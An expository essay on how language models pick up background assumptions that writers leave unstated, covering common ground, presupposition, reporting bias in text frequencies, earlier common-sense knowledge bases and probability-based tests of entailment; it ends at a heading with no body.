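# How language models absorb unstated background assumptions from training text

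## What writers leave unsaid and why models need it

Writers leave out most of what their readers already know. A recipe writer, for example, does not explain that eggs break. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn mainly from such writing, but their users expect them to know what the writers left out. Each piece of that knowledge is a background assumption, something a writer or speaker takes for granted without saying it and expects others to take for granted too.

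Suppose Bob asks Alice to stay for another coffee, and she answers, "I have to walk my dog!" Weir, Poliak and Van Durme (2020), in *Probing Neural Language Models for Human Tacit Assumptions*, use her answer to show that Alice need not add that she is a person, that people have dogs and that dogs need walking. Bob also has to infer that the dog is alive, that it is somewhere else, probably at home, and that it cannot take itself out. To understand that Alice is declining the coffee, he has to assume that the walk is due this evening, that it takes time, that she cannot do it while sitting at the table, and that owners owe their dogs this sort of care.

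### Common ground, presupposition and the maxim of quantity

Bob can fill all this in because he and Alice have a lot of common ground, meaning beliefs that people in a conversation treat as shared. In *Common Ground*, the philosopher Robert Stalnaker (2002) counts a proposition as common ground in a group if all the members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, which is weaker than believing it, so two people can base a conversation on an assumption that neither of them believes.

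For information to be common ground, people must be able to rely on each other knowing it, not just know it themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives the example of Betty, who emails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow and then sends Barney the same message separately. Both men know she is coming, but neither can rely on the other knowing it. If she had emailed them jointly, each could rely on the other knowing too.

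The psychologist Herbert Clark, in the *Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science* (2025), thinks people more plausibly rely on some basis they can both see, such as an agreement they made or a community they both belong to, than work through Stalnaker's ladder of beliefs about beliefs. He counts 30 separate propositions in the ladder for two people at only four levels, and more than 11,000 for a group of ten. Clark separates personal common ground, which comes from experiences that particular people had together, from communal common ground, which comes with membership of a group such as dentists or English speakers. The name of Alice's dog is personal common ground, whereas the fact that dogs need walking is communal, because Bob could count on almost any adult to know it. Reporters and other writers get no feedback from their readers as they write, so they have to imagine who those readers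 are and guess what communal common ground they share, and they can leave out whatever they guess correctly.

A presupposition is something that a sentence takes as already true. Alice's words "my dog" presuppose that she has one. The usual test, which Abrusán (2020), in *Presuppositions*, describes as the one point on which everybody in the field agrees, is to embed the sentence in a question, a doubt or a condition and see which inferences survive. "Do I have to walk my dog?" and "If I have to walk my dog, I'll be late" both still imply a dog. Neither implies that a walk is due, because that was the part Alice asserted. The general fact that dogs need walking hangs on no particular word in her sentence, so it is a background assumption without being a presupposition in this narrow sense. (Stalnaker would say that it is speakers who presuppose things, and that talk of sentences doing so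 is shorthand.)

Speakers can also presuppose things their hearers didn't already know. In Stalnaker's best-known example, a speaker says she cannot come to a meeting because she has to pick up her sister at the airport. A colleague who had never heard of the sister adds her existence to the common ground, since people can be trusted to know whether they have sisters. Bob might learn of the dog in the same way. Presuppositions can also be false, as when someone looks at a man holding his baby daughter and asks, "how old is he?"

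Paul Grice's maxims of quantity help explain why Alice stops where she does. *Logic and Conversation* (1975) describes conversation as a cooperative activity and proposes maxims that speakers generally follow. The two on quantity are "Make your contribution as informative as is required" and do not make it more informative than that. Grice gave the example of someone mending a car who asks a helper for four screws and expects to get exactly that many, not a couple and not half a dozen. He doubted whether the second maxim was needed, because excess information might only waste time and a separate maxim, "Be relevant", might already rule it out. But he also saw that hearers look for a point in surplus information and can be misled as a result. If Alice had explained that dogs need walking, Bob might have wondered whether she thought him slow.

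Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, apply the maxim to written text. Writers leave out what readers can be expected to know or work out, so how often a fact appears in text is a poor measure of how common it is in the world.

Much of what writers leave out in this way is what most people believe about a kind of thing, such as that bears have claws. Weir and colleagues call these beliefs stereotypic tacit assumptions, a term from a 1978 paper by the linguist Ellen Prince. She distinguished assumptions about a whole class (people have dogs) from tacit assumptions about particular individuals (Alice has a dog). A stereotypic tacit assumption need not be strictly true, so "countries have presidents" counts as one even though plenty of countries have no president.

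### Four kinds of assumption

Stereotypic assumptions are only part of what Bob supplied. Sorting background assumptions by subject helps because models learn different kinds from different evidence and get them wrong in different ways.

| Kind | In Alice's answer | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| How the physical world works | She cannot be at the table and out with the dog at once | Solid objects keep their shape; nobody can grab what is out of reach |
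| What is typical of kinds of things | Dogs need walking | Bears have claws |
| What people want and expect of each other | Owners look after their pets; "I have to" is a polite refusal | People act for reasons, such as to get food or avoid a loss |
| What the present situation is | "I" is Alice, and the walk is due this evening | The date, the place, who is speaking to whom |

Several of the physical and psychological examples come from Gordon and Van Durme, who suggest that people don't write such knowledge down because they are born with it or learn it by handling objects before they can talk. Gordon and Van Durme also describe knowledge that is part of what words mean and that people rarely state, for example, that something above an object is not also below it, or that someone who dies is then dead.

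These kinds of assumption overlap. Ice cream melts in a hot car because of physics, but melting is also typical of ice cream. Assumptions about the situation are more distinct because, unlike the laws of physics, they change with every conversation. Clark notes that words such as "here", "now", "yesterday" and "I" only make sense to someone who knows the occasion on which they were used. Reading "yesterday" in a million pages does not teach a model what day it is for the person typing.

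### What a model learns from, and what it is for

A language model assigns probabilities to text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of its training, the model receives a passage and gives every possible next word (strictly, every next word or piece of a word) a probability. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the word the writer really used would have scored a little higher. Developers repeat this over trillions of words. The probability of a whole passage is the product of these single steps, each one conditional on everything before it:

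p(w₁ … w_N) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(w_N | w₁ … w_{N−1})

The training procedure doesn't label facts as true or as too obvious to mention. Still, a model that has somehow encoded the fact that dogs need walking will better predict how a story continues when its heroine gets home late and finds the dog at the door. Weir and colleagues tested two early models that learned by filling in blanked-out words, and concluded that stereotypic assumptions "fall out" of such training as a by-product.

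Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or an agent. Developers train the model further on example conversations, ratings of its answers and tasks whose results a program can check. An agent is a language model that completes a task over several steps by using tools, for instance to run commands, search the web or send email.

People follow the maxim of quantity when they make requests of assistants and agents. Someone who tells an agent to clear out an old folder does not add that it should keep the only copy of her thesis. Clark doubts that chatbots share enough common ground with their users to handle such omissions well. He argues that because chatbots have no hometown, childhood or profession, they can establish little personal common ground, and the only community they share with an English-speaking user is that of English speakers. He also says a nuclear physicist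 will wonder whether a chatbot can discuss leptons, which current models can do. His point about personal common ground has held up better, because a model does not know that this folder holds a thesis unless the user or the surrounding software supplies that information.

### Having a fact, using it, and its being true this time

People often mistake evidence on one of three separate questions for evidence on another: whether a model has a background fact, whether it uses the fact unprompted, and whether the fact holds in the situation at hand.

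Suppose Alice uses a model to plan her evenings. She asks it whether dogs need walking, and it says yes. Her question is a simple probe, a test of whether a model holds a particular piece of knowledge. The answer is only weak evidence that the model will leave half an hour for the walk when she asks for a plan without mentioning the dog. Similarly, a model can know that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed and still advise its owner to go there on foot. If the dog has just had an operation and the vet has ordered rest, a plan that includes a walk is a bad one, even though dogs generally need walking.

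Stereotypic tacit assumptions are defaults that most people would accept, but they have exceptions. A model that has learned them perfectly will still be wrong about unusual cases unless it detects that they are unusual.

### Earlier attempts to write common sense down

Computer scientists ran into versions of all three questions decades before language models, when they tried to give machines common sense by stating it in formal logic. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, wanted a program that would decide what to do by proving that a plan would reach its goal. In one of their test cases, a person looks up a friend's number in the phone book and dials it, and the program has to prove that the two will then be in conversation. McCarthy and Hayes wrote down premises that seemed sufficient, such as that the caller has a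 phone book and a telephone, and that the friend is in the book and at home. The proof failed because the premises didn't guarantee that the caller would still have the telephone, or that the friend would still be at home, after the caller looked up the number.

They could add a premise to that effect, but every action would need a similar premise for each property it doesn't change. They estimated that n actions and m changeable properties might require mn such premises. A toy world with 100 actions and 1,000 properties would need up to 100,000 statements that a property stays the same. This is the frame problem, which McCarthy later defined in *The Frame Problem Today* (1986) as the problem of "avoiding having to state what doesn't change when an action occurs".

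The frame problem has been more or less solved as a problem in logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the solution as a general rule that an action leaves a property unchanged unless there is evidence to the contrary. Classical logic cannot express such a rule because adding a fact to a classical theory never removes a conclusion. Researchers therefore had to develop logics in which conclusions can be withdrawn.

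Two other difficulties were harder to solve. McCarthy and Hayes themselves recognized one of them, which is that the exceptions to a rule about phoning a friend are each easy to state but impossible to list in full. The page with the number may be torn out, the caller may be blind, the phone system may be down, or the friend may suddenly fall ill. They proposed letting the program conclude that a call "normally" succeeds, but warned that the idea was tentative and might prove useless.

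Philosophers took up the problem of relevance. If a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard to make tea, the relevant fact is that someone can now fill the cup, but if it is cleaning the cupboard, the relevant fact is that part of the shelf is now bare. Even with both facts in its database, the robot needs a way to tell which one bears on the job, and a rule for deciding that would itself depend on the context. No number of additional facts would give the robot a way to choose which ones to use.

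Cyc, which Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is a hand-built store of the facts that experts never think to mention. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) gives as examples "if someone dies, they stay dead" and the fact that you cannot pick something up unless you are near it. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) reports that the collection had reached about 1.5 million concepts and 25 million rules and assertions. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (2023), Lenat and Gary Marcus put the labour at four decades and 2,000 person-years. The work took that long even with shortcuts. To avoid stating separately that no dog is a cat and no cat is a horse, Cyc's staff loaded the Linnaean classification of living things and added one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one falls under the other. They also had to restate each new item in its most general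 useful form before entering it, and a tool flagged conflicts with existing entries.

Even so, Cyc's knowledge had odd gaps. Gordon and Van Durme repeat Lenat's story that Cyc once concluded that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because every person from that period in its database was. Lenat asked how far one could get with something simpler that lacked everyday common sense, and *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI* (2025) describes the question as still open. It also lists translation, speech understanding and spelling correction among Cyc's original uses that have since seen great progress. For those uses, at least, entering the facts by hand seems to have been unnecessary.

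Other projects relied on the public to type in this knowledge. Open Mind Common Sense collected plain-English statements from internet users, and these were used to build a network called ConceptNet. *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) reports that ConceptNet started with over 1.6 million assertions linking 300,000 items. For ATOMIC, which appeared in 2019, crowdworkers answered questions about everyday events, such as what a person probably wanted before complimenting someone and how the other person is likely to react.

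Asking people has its own weakness, because they answer as cooperative speakers. Weir and colleagues cite psychologists who had volunteers list the properties of familiar things. People describing a dog will rarely if ever say that it is larger than a pencil, although anyone can confirm it. They list the distinctive properties that come to mind and leave out the facts too obvious to think of, which are the ones the collectors want.

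The list of unstated assumptions also has no natural end. Abrusán tries to rewrite the first sentence of *Wuthering Heights*, in which the narrator has just returned from visiting his landlord, so that it presupposes nothing. The rewrite has to say that he has exactly one landlord, that he is an adult with enough money to rent a home, and that he can move about. Every word added to state an assumption carries assumptions of its own, and Abrusán gives up. In *Toward Annotating Commonsense Inferences in Text*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis set the goal of identifying all or most of the commonsense inferences needed to understand a small collection of short stories, which gives some idea of the scale.

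By 2013, according to Gordon and Van Durme, the dominant approach was to have programs extract general knowledge from the enormous quantity of text already in electronic form, on the theory that the more often a claim appears, the more likely it is to be true. People no longer had to type the knowledge in by hand. But the people who wrote that text had also followed the maxim of quantity, so they left out much of what they expected readers to know already.

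## Why the frequency of a fact in text misleads

These extraction programs relied on repetition, which sometimes works. Knext, which researchers at the University of Rochester built to extract general knowledge, found 327 instances of the claim that the Earth may revolve around the Sun and 126 of the opposite claim. But from the same texts it extracted "a person may have eyes" almost a million times and "a person may have a spleen" fewer than 1,600 times. Gordon and Van Durme call this kind of mismatch between text and the world reporting bias.

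They measured it with two sets of counts. The first, from Google, gives the number of times short runs of words, called n-grams, occur in about a trillion words of web text from around 2006. The second comes from the output of Knext, a program that parses a sentence and generalises from it, so that a report of one man hugging another becomes "a person may hug a person". Knext had produced 73 million distinct claims from newswire, Wikipedia, old books, blogs and two general collections of English.

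In the web text, "murdered" occurs almost four times as often as "breathed" (2,843,529 times compared with 725,034). "Was late" occurs 368,922 times and "was on time" 23,997 times. Mentions of eyes outnumber mentions of spleens by about 390 to one, counting only phrases such as "my eyes" and "her spleen".

These counts are crude, since "was late" also occurs in "it was late", which is about the hour. Knext, which counted only claims about people, still found lateness 31,168 times and punctuality 14 times. The murder figure is less reliable, because Knext instead found breathing more often than murder, 41,215 times to 16,890. This is partly because Knext discards any claim about murder that lacks a victim. Even so, a reader could not learn from either set of counts that everyone breathes all day and hardly anyone commits murder.

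An earlier evaluation of 480 of Knext's claims also suggests that repetition is weak evidence. Judges found claims more acceptable when Knext had extracted them at least twice rather than once, but further repetitions made little difference to the average rating.

### Mentions per occurrence

A simple model accounts for these counts:

mentions = occurrences × mentions per occurrence

A program that only reads text can count only the mentions of an event, so it cannot tell a common event that people seldom mention from a rare one that they mention constantly. The ratio of mentions for two kinds of event is the ratio of their occurrences multiplied by the ratio of their mentions per occurrence. Mentions therefore give an accurate comparison of how often the events occur only if writers mention both at about the same rate per occurrence.

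Crashes are a good test because governments count them. Gordon and Van Durme compared US transport statistics for 2006 with how often phrases such as "car crash" and "plane accident" occur in the web text. The fourth column shows the number of mentions per crash.

| Vehicle | Crashes | Mentions | Mentions per crash | Miles travelled per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4,341,688 | 1,748,832 | 0.4 | 387,562 |
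| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 | 122,209 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | about 7,300 | 79,746,988 |

Planes account for about one in 53,500 of these crashes, but a learner that relied on mentions would put their share at 23%. It would do even worse if it used mentions and the distance people travel to estimate the risk per mile. Per mile, motorcycles crash about three times as often as cars, and cars about 200 times as often as planes. But there are about 91 mentions of plane crashes per million miles flown, 22 of motorcycle crashes per million miles ridden and one of car crashes per million miles driven, so the learner would rank flying as the most dangerous and driving as the safest.

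The two datasets match only roughly. The crashes all happened in the United States in one year, but a web page from 2006 may discuss a crash in another country, another decade or a film. A lawyer's advertisement can mention car accidents without reporting one, and the phrase search misses a sentence like "she drove into a tree". Many of these errors affect all three vehicles and partly cancel out in a comparison. The remaining errors are too small to close the gap. Even if the relevant number of plane crashes were a hundred times higher, writers would still have mentioned each one about 180 times as often as each car crash.

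Our World in Data's more recent *Does the news reflect what we die from?* (2025) matches the years better, comparing 15 causes of death in the United States in 2023 with that year's articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and Fox News. Heart disease and cancer accounted for 56% of the deaths and 7% of the coverage. In the *New York Times*, homicide's share of coverage was 43 times its share of deaths, and terrorism's was over 18,000 times. The terrorism figure is inflated because it counts only the 16 deaths in the United States but includes articles about terrorism in conflicts abroad. This problem doesn't affect the result for heart disease and cancer. In the methods note, Acisu (2025) repeated the count on more than 200 American news sources and got similar shares, with somewhat more coverage of cancer.

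### What writers choose to report

Gordon and Van Durme offer five hypotheses about what determines the mention rate and illustrate them with examples and a few counts. Other researchers have since tested some of these hypotheses more carefully.

The more expected something is, the less likely people are to make it the point of a sentence. People don't normally say "I paid for the book and then I owned it", but "I crashed my car. It was totalled" is natural because the damage could have been slight. Experiments support this hypothesis. In *Stored object knowledge and the production of referring expressions*, people described objects such as tomatoes, nearly always as "the tomato" or "the yellow tomato". The less typical the object's colour was, the more people mentioned it (a correlation of −0.86 between typicality and mentioning the colour).

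Readers' expectations also depend on what the writer has just told them. If an article calls someone a Canadian citizen, readers will assume she was born in Canada, so the writer has little reason to mention her birthplace unless it was elsewhere, as in "an Egyptian-born Canadian". A program that learned only from the birthplaces people mention could predict that most Canadians were born abroad.

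People also report things they care about, even when these are unsurprising. A story about forest fires in California will list the homes destroyed and the people hurt, but most readers wouldn't notice if it left out the number of chipmunks harmed. In the web text, "won the race" occurs more than six times as often as "lost the race", although most races have at least as many losers as winners. "Brown hair" occurs 594,997 times despite being extremely common, presumably because people care what others look like. Surprise still plays a part, since "red hair" occurs 382,989 times, far more than the share of people who have it would predict.

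This hypothesis about value and the one about expected facts make opposite predictions, so together they can explain almost any count once it is known. Testing them properly would require a separate measure of how much people value something. Deaths are a hard case for the hypothesis about value. People care about them a great deal, but Our World in Data found that heart disease, which caused 29% of the deaths, got 2.8% of the coverage in the *New York Times*. Nearly 2,000 Americans die of it every day, so a daily headline about it would never change.

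People rarely write about trivial facts, even unusual ones. A scratch on the left bicep may be rarer than a pregnancy, but hardly anyone mentions it in writing. This comparison is difficult to test because nobody keeps statistics on scratched biceps. If it is right, a fact could be scarce in text for at least three reasons: it is rare in the world, it is too obvious to mention, like having a spleen, or nobody cares about it.

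How often a text mentions a fact also depends on its genre. Gordon and Van Durme expect sports pages to overreport sport, and encyclopaedias to differ from novels. Acisu counted only articles that mentioned a cause of death several times, which made the already low coverage of strokes and cancer look even lower, mainly because obituaries name the cause only once. So someone who learned about death from obituaries would get a different picture from someone who learned about it from news reports. By contrast, the three news outlets had similar priorities despite their politics.

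Their last hypothesis is that people never state some basic knowledge, such as that walking involves moving one's legs or that people cannot walk through walls. "Never" is too strong, since their paper states these facts and Cyc's staff typed in many like them. But when people almost never mention a fact, its count in text stays near zero however often the thing happens, and no correction to the count can recover it. A reader would have to infer such facts from sentences that take them for granted, as "both my legs hurt" takes for granted that the speaker has two legs.

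### What a larger corpus changes

Collecting ten times as much text of the same kind multiplies every count by about ten and leaves the ratios roughly the same. Planes would still account for 23% of the crash mentions. The larger sample reduces random error, but random error didn't cause the skew. Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* about the captions that train image models. People writing captions rarely count objects or say which is on the left, and they point out that collecting more captions does not change these habits.

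A larger corpus does help with facts that writers mention only rarely. The 47,216 references to somebody's spleen are enough to establish that people have spleens, and a corpus of ten trillion words would contain perhaps half a million. A larger corpus is therefore better evidence that something can happen or exist, but no better evidence of how often it does.

These counts affect language models as well as the older extraction programs. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) examined the open model OLMo at six points in its training and found that it was more likely to recall facts that occurred more often in the corpus. The pattern appeared early and grew stronger. However, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) found in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* that very large models had overcome some of the distortion for the typical colours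 of objects.

Training does not by itself penalise the distortion, because the model's task is to predict text. Suppose a writer records flips of a fair coin, reporting every tails but only one heads in ten. The text will contain ten tails for every heads, and a model that predicts it perfectly will give tails a probability of about 91%. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) likewise argues that a model's probabilities for sentences should reflect the coin's bias if the writer always reports the outcome, but otherwise may reflect the writer's choices.

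For some purposes, the distorted frequencies are more useful than accurate ones. Gordon and Van Durme note that if someone mentions that John is a person, it is more helpful to infer that he probably has a job than that he has skin cells.

### Text written for other purposes

Changing the ratios requires text whose writers had a reason to mention different things. Teaching material is an obvious candidate, since learners do not yet know what everyone else knows. Speech to children supports this only in part. *Brown Bear, Brown Bear, What Do You See?* found that adults use more redundant colour words with children than with other adults, so they do state more of the obvious. But *Children hear more about what is atypical than what is typical* found that the adjectives in nearly 2,000 adjective-noun pairs from parents' speech mostly marked unusual features. Parents are more likely, for example,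 to mention the colour of a purple carrot than of an orange one.

Written instructions look more promising, but they make up little of the web. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned web corpus of 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) by format. Tutorials, which include recipes and repair guides, made up only 3.6%, compared with 22.9% for personal blogs, 11.5% for product pages and 9.0% for news articles. They trained 512 small models on different mixtures and used the results to predict the best mixture for particular tests. For HellaSwag, in which a model picks the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene, the predicted mixture raised the share of tutorials to 20.2% and nearly tripled the share of pages about homes and hobbies.

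This is suggestive, but HellaSwag takes many of its questions from the how-to site WikiHow, so tutorials may help partly because they resemble the test. Wettig and colleagues also trained larger models on a mixture of formats chosen for both HellaSwag and a test of academic knowledge. HellaSwag scores rose from 57.5% to 60.9%, and scores on PIQA, a test of physical common sense, rose from 71.3% to 74.1%. Scores on a test of social common sense fell from 49.9% to 47.4%. The mixture contained more tutorials than the original corpus and about six times as much academic writing, so it is hard to tell which change affected which scores.

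Training on text that merely looks educational can lower a model's scores on tests of common sense. A popular filter called FineWeb-Edu keeps the web pages that a classifier rates highest for educational value. In the same experiments, it raised scores on the academic test from 30.3% to 34.3% but lowered scores on HellaSwag to 56.0% and on PIQA to 69.9%. The filter quadrupled the share of encyclopaedia-style articles and halved the share of pages about homes and hobbies. Encyclopaedia articles tend to leave out everyday knowledge, such as how to open a jar, because their readers already have it.

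Developers can also have a model rewrite web pages in a teaching format. In *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) did this at large scale, turning pages into tutorials, FAQs, tables and maths problems. Models trained on an even mix of rewritten and original text did better overall than models trained on a strong web corpus, but worse on the commonsense tests HellaSwag and PIQA. With tables, for instance, the HellaSwag score was 7.66 against 9.25 on the paper's scale. Some of the gap may come from the source pages, which the researchers selected with the same kind of educational filter. But rewriting seems to lose something too, because models trained only on rewritten text did worse still, and adding the original pages back helped mainly on the commonsense tests.

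Niklaus and colleagues blame the loss of linguistic variety. Another likely reason is that they prompted the model to reorganise the information in each page. If a page doesn't mention that eggs break, a tutorial made from it may not either.

Some recent methods directly prompt a model to write the missing material. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) gives a model the beginning and end of a web document and prompts it to insert the reasoning and "any missing background knowledge" in between. *Mining Hidden Thoughts from Texts* (2025) has a model reconstruct what an author was thinking, including facts that the text presupposes. In the simple model, these prompts raise the mention rate of things that human writers leave out.

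It is unclear how far these methods correct the frequencies, because they are designed to improve training, not to match how often things happen. The model doing the writing can supply only assumptions it has already learned, mostly from the same biased text. It may also leave things out, as people do, since Kamath and colleagues found reporting bias in captions written by language models too. But for the same photographs, caption writers given more demanding instructions produced two to three times as many captions that counted objects or described where they were.

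## How sentences reveal assumptions they do not state

A text can contain evidence for a fact it never states. For example, "Both my legs hurt" is evidence that people have two legs. Gordon and Van Durme list four constructions that provide such evidence. They had extraction programs in mind, but language models train on the same kinds of sentences.

### Four revealing constructions

The sentence about sore legs presupposes that the speaker has two, and Gordon and Van Durme infer from it that a person normally does. From "I forgot the money to buy groceries" they infer, more cautiously, that a person may use money to buy things. Generalizing from one speaker to people in general is risky, because "Both my cats are ill" has the same form, yet people don't normally have two cats. Telling the cases apart takes text from many speakers. In a large enough collection, people also mention "all three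 of my cats", but almost nobody mentions "all three of my legs".

Other sentences describe an expected event that did not happen. "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that a dropped glass will often break. A program that only tallied outcomes would count this sentence as evidence that glasses survive, even though the word "but" implies that breaking was expected. Gordon and the computer scientist Lenhart Schubert had already used such disconfirmed expectations to learn rules of common sense. They used a similar method to learn how often things happen. For example, "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep at least daily. Such inferences hold only for people who do the thing at all. A sentence about an author who hasn't written a book in years is evidence only about how often authors write books, since most people never write one.

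"But" can mislead too, because it also joins plain contrasts. "My sister is tall but my brother is short" reveals no expectation about the siblings of tall women. When "but" does signal an expectation, it is the speaker's, so "He's a banker, but he's honest" is better evidence of what the speaker thinks of bankers than of what bankers are like.

In an implicit denial, the writer says that something lacks a feature, which would be pointless unless readers expected it. "The tree had no branches" therefore suggests that trees usually have branches, whereas writers have no reason to mention that a tree had no wheels. Some sentences support only weak inferences. From "Molly handed me a blue pencil", Gordon and Van Durme infer only that pencils are probably not always blue, and the sentence doesn't indicate their usual colour. Sometimes the expectation is specific to the situation. "The hotel had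 no pool" implies that guests might have hoped for one, not that most hotels have one.

The last construction refers to an individual. Someone who writes about "the man I met yesterday" mentions the meeting only to identify the man, but a reader can infer from it that a person may meet a man. Text can therefore record ordinary events that no one would report for their own sake. However, writers tend to identify a thing by a feature that similar things lack, so unusual events are still overrepresented. Gordon and Van Durme note that a "plane that crashed" still appears far more often than a "plane that landed".

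All four inferences depend on reading the sentence correctly. Gordon and Van Durme's extraction program, Knext, extracted the claim that pigs may fly from the idiom "when pigs fly", and the claim that lies may be true from repeated mentions of the film *True Lies*. Song lyrics copied across many websites further inflate some counts. Gordon and Van Durme suggest giving more weight to a claim that appears in several different constructions than to one repeated in the same words. They offer this as a partial remedy and say that reporting bias may ultimately limit how much human knowledge anyone can learn from text.

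They also had to choose the constructions by hand. Nobody gives a language model such a list, so it matters whether the probabilities of text alone contain this kind of evidence. If they do, a good enough predictor would have to learn it.

### A speaker who avoids redundancy

*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) gives a mathematical argument for the claim in its title. It treats the meaning of a sentence x, written ⟦x⟧, as the set of possible worlds in which x is true. Sentence x entails sentence y if y is true in every world where x is true, or ⟦x⟧ ⊆ ⟦y⟧. For example, suppose John has between zero and three cats. "John has at least two cats" is true in the two-cat and three-cat worlds. "John has at least one cat" is also true in both, so the first sentence entails the second.

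The argument also needs an assumption about how people choose what to write. The simplest speaker in the paper picks at random among the sentences that he or she believes. After saying x, such a speaker is just as likely to say y as to repeat x if x entails y, and less likely otherwise, since y will sometimes be false. Real people don't talk like this, so Merrill and colleagues define a Gricean speaker, who weighs the information a text would give a listener against the cost of producing it. A Gricean speaker who believes the world to be in state w produces a text z with probability

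`p(z | w) ∝ exp(α I_ℓ(z; w) − c(z))`

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". The cost c(z) can be the text's length or some other measure of complexity, and α is a positive number that sets how heavily information counts. I_ℓ(z; w) is the information that the text gives a listener ℓ. It equals log ℓ(w | z) − log ℓ(w), the rise in the log of the probability that the listener assigns to w. Having said x, the speaker goes on to say y with probability

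`p(y | x, w) ∝ exp(α I_ℓ(y | x; w) − c(y))`

where I_ℓ(y | x; w) counts only what y adds to x. The listener in this model absorbs everything at the first hearing. If x has already settled that y is true, hearing y adds exactly zero.

A language model never observes w. It trains on texts from many speakers with different beliefs, so the probability it should learn for a text, p(z), is an average over all of them. Merrill and colleagues' theorem gives a test for entailment that uses only these averages:

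`⟦x⟧ ⊆ ⟦y⟧ ⟺ p(xy)/p(x$) = p(yy)/p(y$)`

Here `$` marks the end of a text. So `p(xy)` is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y, and `p(x$)` is the probability that it is x alone.

The left side measures how often speakers go on from x to y compared with how often they stop after x. Stopping takes little effort and adds no information. Going on to y takes more effort, which lowers the ratio, but any information y adds raises it. On the right side, the speaker says y twice. The repetition adds no information, so only the effort affects the ratio. If x entails y, saying y after x also adds no information, so it is about as rare as a repetition, and the two sides are equal. If x doesn't entail y, speakers who believe y have a reason to add it and speakers who disbelieve it won't, so the two sides will normally differ.

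Suppose a corpus by Gricean speakers contained the following numbers of texts, all of them invented for illustration.

| x | y | Opens with x, y ÷ x alone | Opens with y, y ÷ y alone | Does x entail y? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have a cat | 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005 | 100 ÷ 20,000 = 0.005 | Yes |
| I have a cat | I have two cats | 400 ÷ 20,000 = 0.02 | 50 ÷ 10,000 = 0.005 | No |
| I have two cats | I have no pets | 0 ÷ 10,000 = 0 | 30 ÷ 6,000 = 0.005 | No |

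Here, a sentence that adds no information is 200 times less common than stopping. "I have a cat" is exactly that rare after "I have two cats". In the opposite order, the second sentence does add information, so it appears four times as often as a repetition would. The contradiction in the last row never appears. Someone who understood no English could work out the answers from the counts.

The theorem needs a correction. According to an erratum, the two sides can also be equal when y nearly contradicts x. Very few speakers are then in a position to say both x and y, but those few convey so much by adding y that the average can be the same as for a repetition.

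Counting also isn't feasible except for very short sentences. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting pairs of four-word sentences would take about 10 billion sentences of text, roughly what OpenAI's 2020 model GPT-3 was trained on. Each additional word multiplies the text required by about 21, because they assume that predicting a word is about as hard as choosing among 20 options. Ten-word sentences would take some ten million times as much text as GPT-3 had. Even a corpus of ten trillion words would be too small by a factor of around 100,000.

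A language model might get around this because it can assign a probability to a sentence it has never seen. Merrill and colleagues built a miniature language with three possible worlds and seven utterances, one for each combination of worlds in which an utterance could be true. A simulated Gricean speaker produced up to 10 million texts, and they tested about 1.1 million pairs. The test separated entailed from non-entailed pairs better than chance. It worked better with a simple model that predicts each utterance from the previous two than with raw counts of whole texts.

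They doubted that this would carry over to large models and natural language. The test depends on p(yy), the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row. People almost never do this, so a model can be badly wrong about it and still predict ordinary text very well.

### Testing real models on real sentences

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried it anyway. They took four standard collections of sentence pairs in which crowdworkers had written or judged whether one sentence entails the other, and added five artificial sets on particular constructions, such as "and" and "or", numbers, and passives. Twelve models supplied the probabilities. These ranged from the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to Llama 2 with 70 billion, and all are much weaker than current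 models. For each pair the researchers calculated a score, which is the 2022 test in logarithms:

`Ê_p(x, y) = log(p(xy)/p(x$)) − log(p(yy)/p(y$))`

In theory, a score of zero means entailment, and pairs without entailment should mostly score higher. In the invented table, the first pair would score 0 and the second would score log 4, or about 1.4.

Across the four standard collections, the scores distinguished entailment from non-entailment well above chance, though far from perfectly, and generally better than a baseline that used only sentence length. Models that were better at predicting text were also better at this. In Pythia, an open model with saved checkpoints, the ability grew through training and rose sharply on three of the collections at about a billion tokens.

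But pairs with entailment had the higher scores, the reverse of what the theory predicts. The models were treating sentences entailed by the previous one as more likely continuations than sentences that weren't. The pattern held when the researchers left contradictions out, so low scores for contradictions don't fully explain it. They also trained a small classifier to weight the logs of the four probabilities to best predict entailment. Its weights mostly had reversed signs too, though it relied less on the two terms involving y alone. One reason may be that these models are prone to copying, and so overestimate p(yy).

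Results on the artificial sets were mixed. Passives, for example, followed the reversed pattern, but sentences with "and" and "or" fitted the original theory, and sentences with numbers mostly did too. A score that means opposite things for different constructions would be a poor way to find out what a model assumes. Probabilities are hard to interpret in any case. *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language* (2025) warns against using them as a general test of grammar because violations of syntax, meaning and conversational sense may all make a sentence less probable.

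### Why people write what already follows

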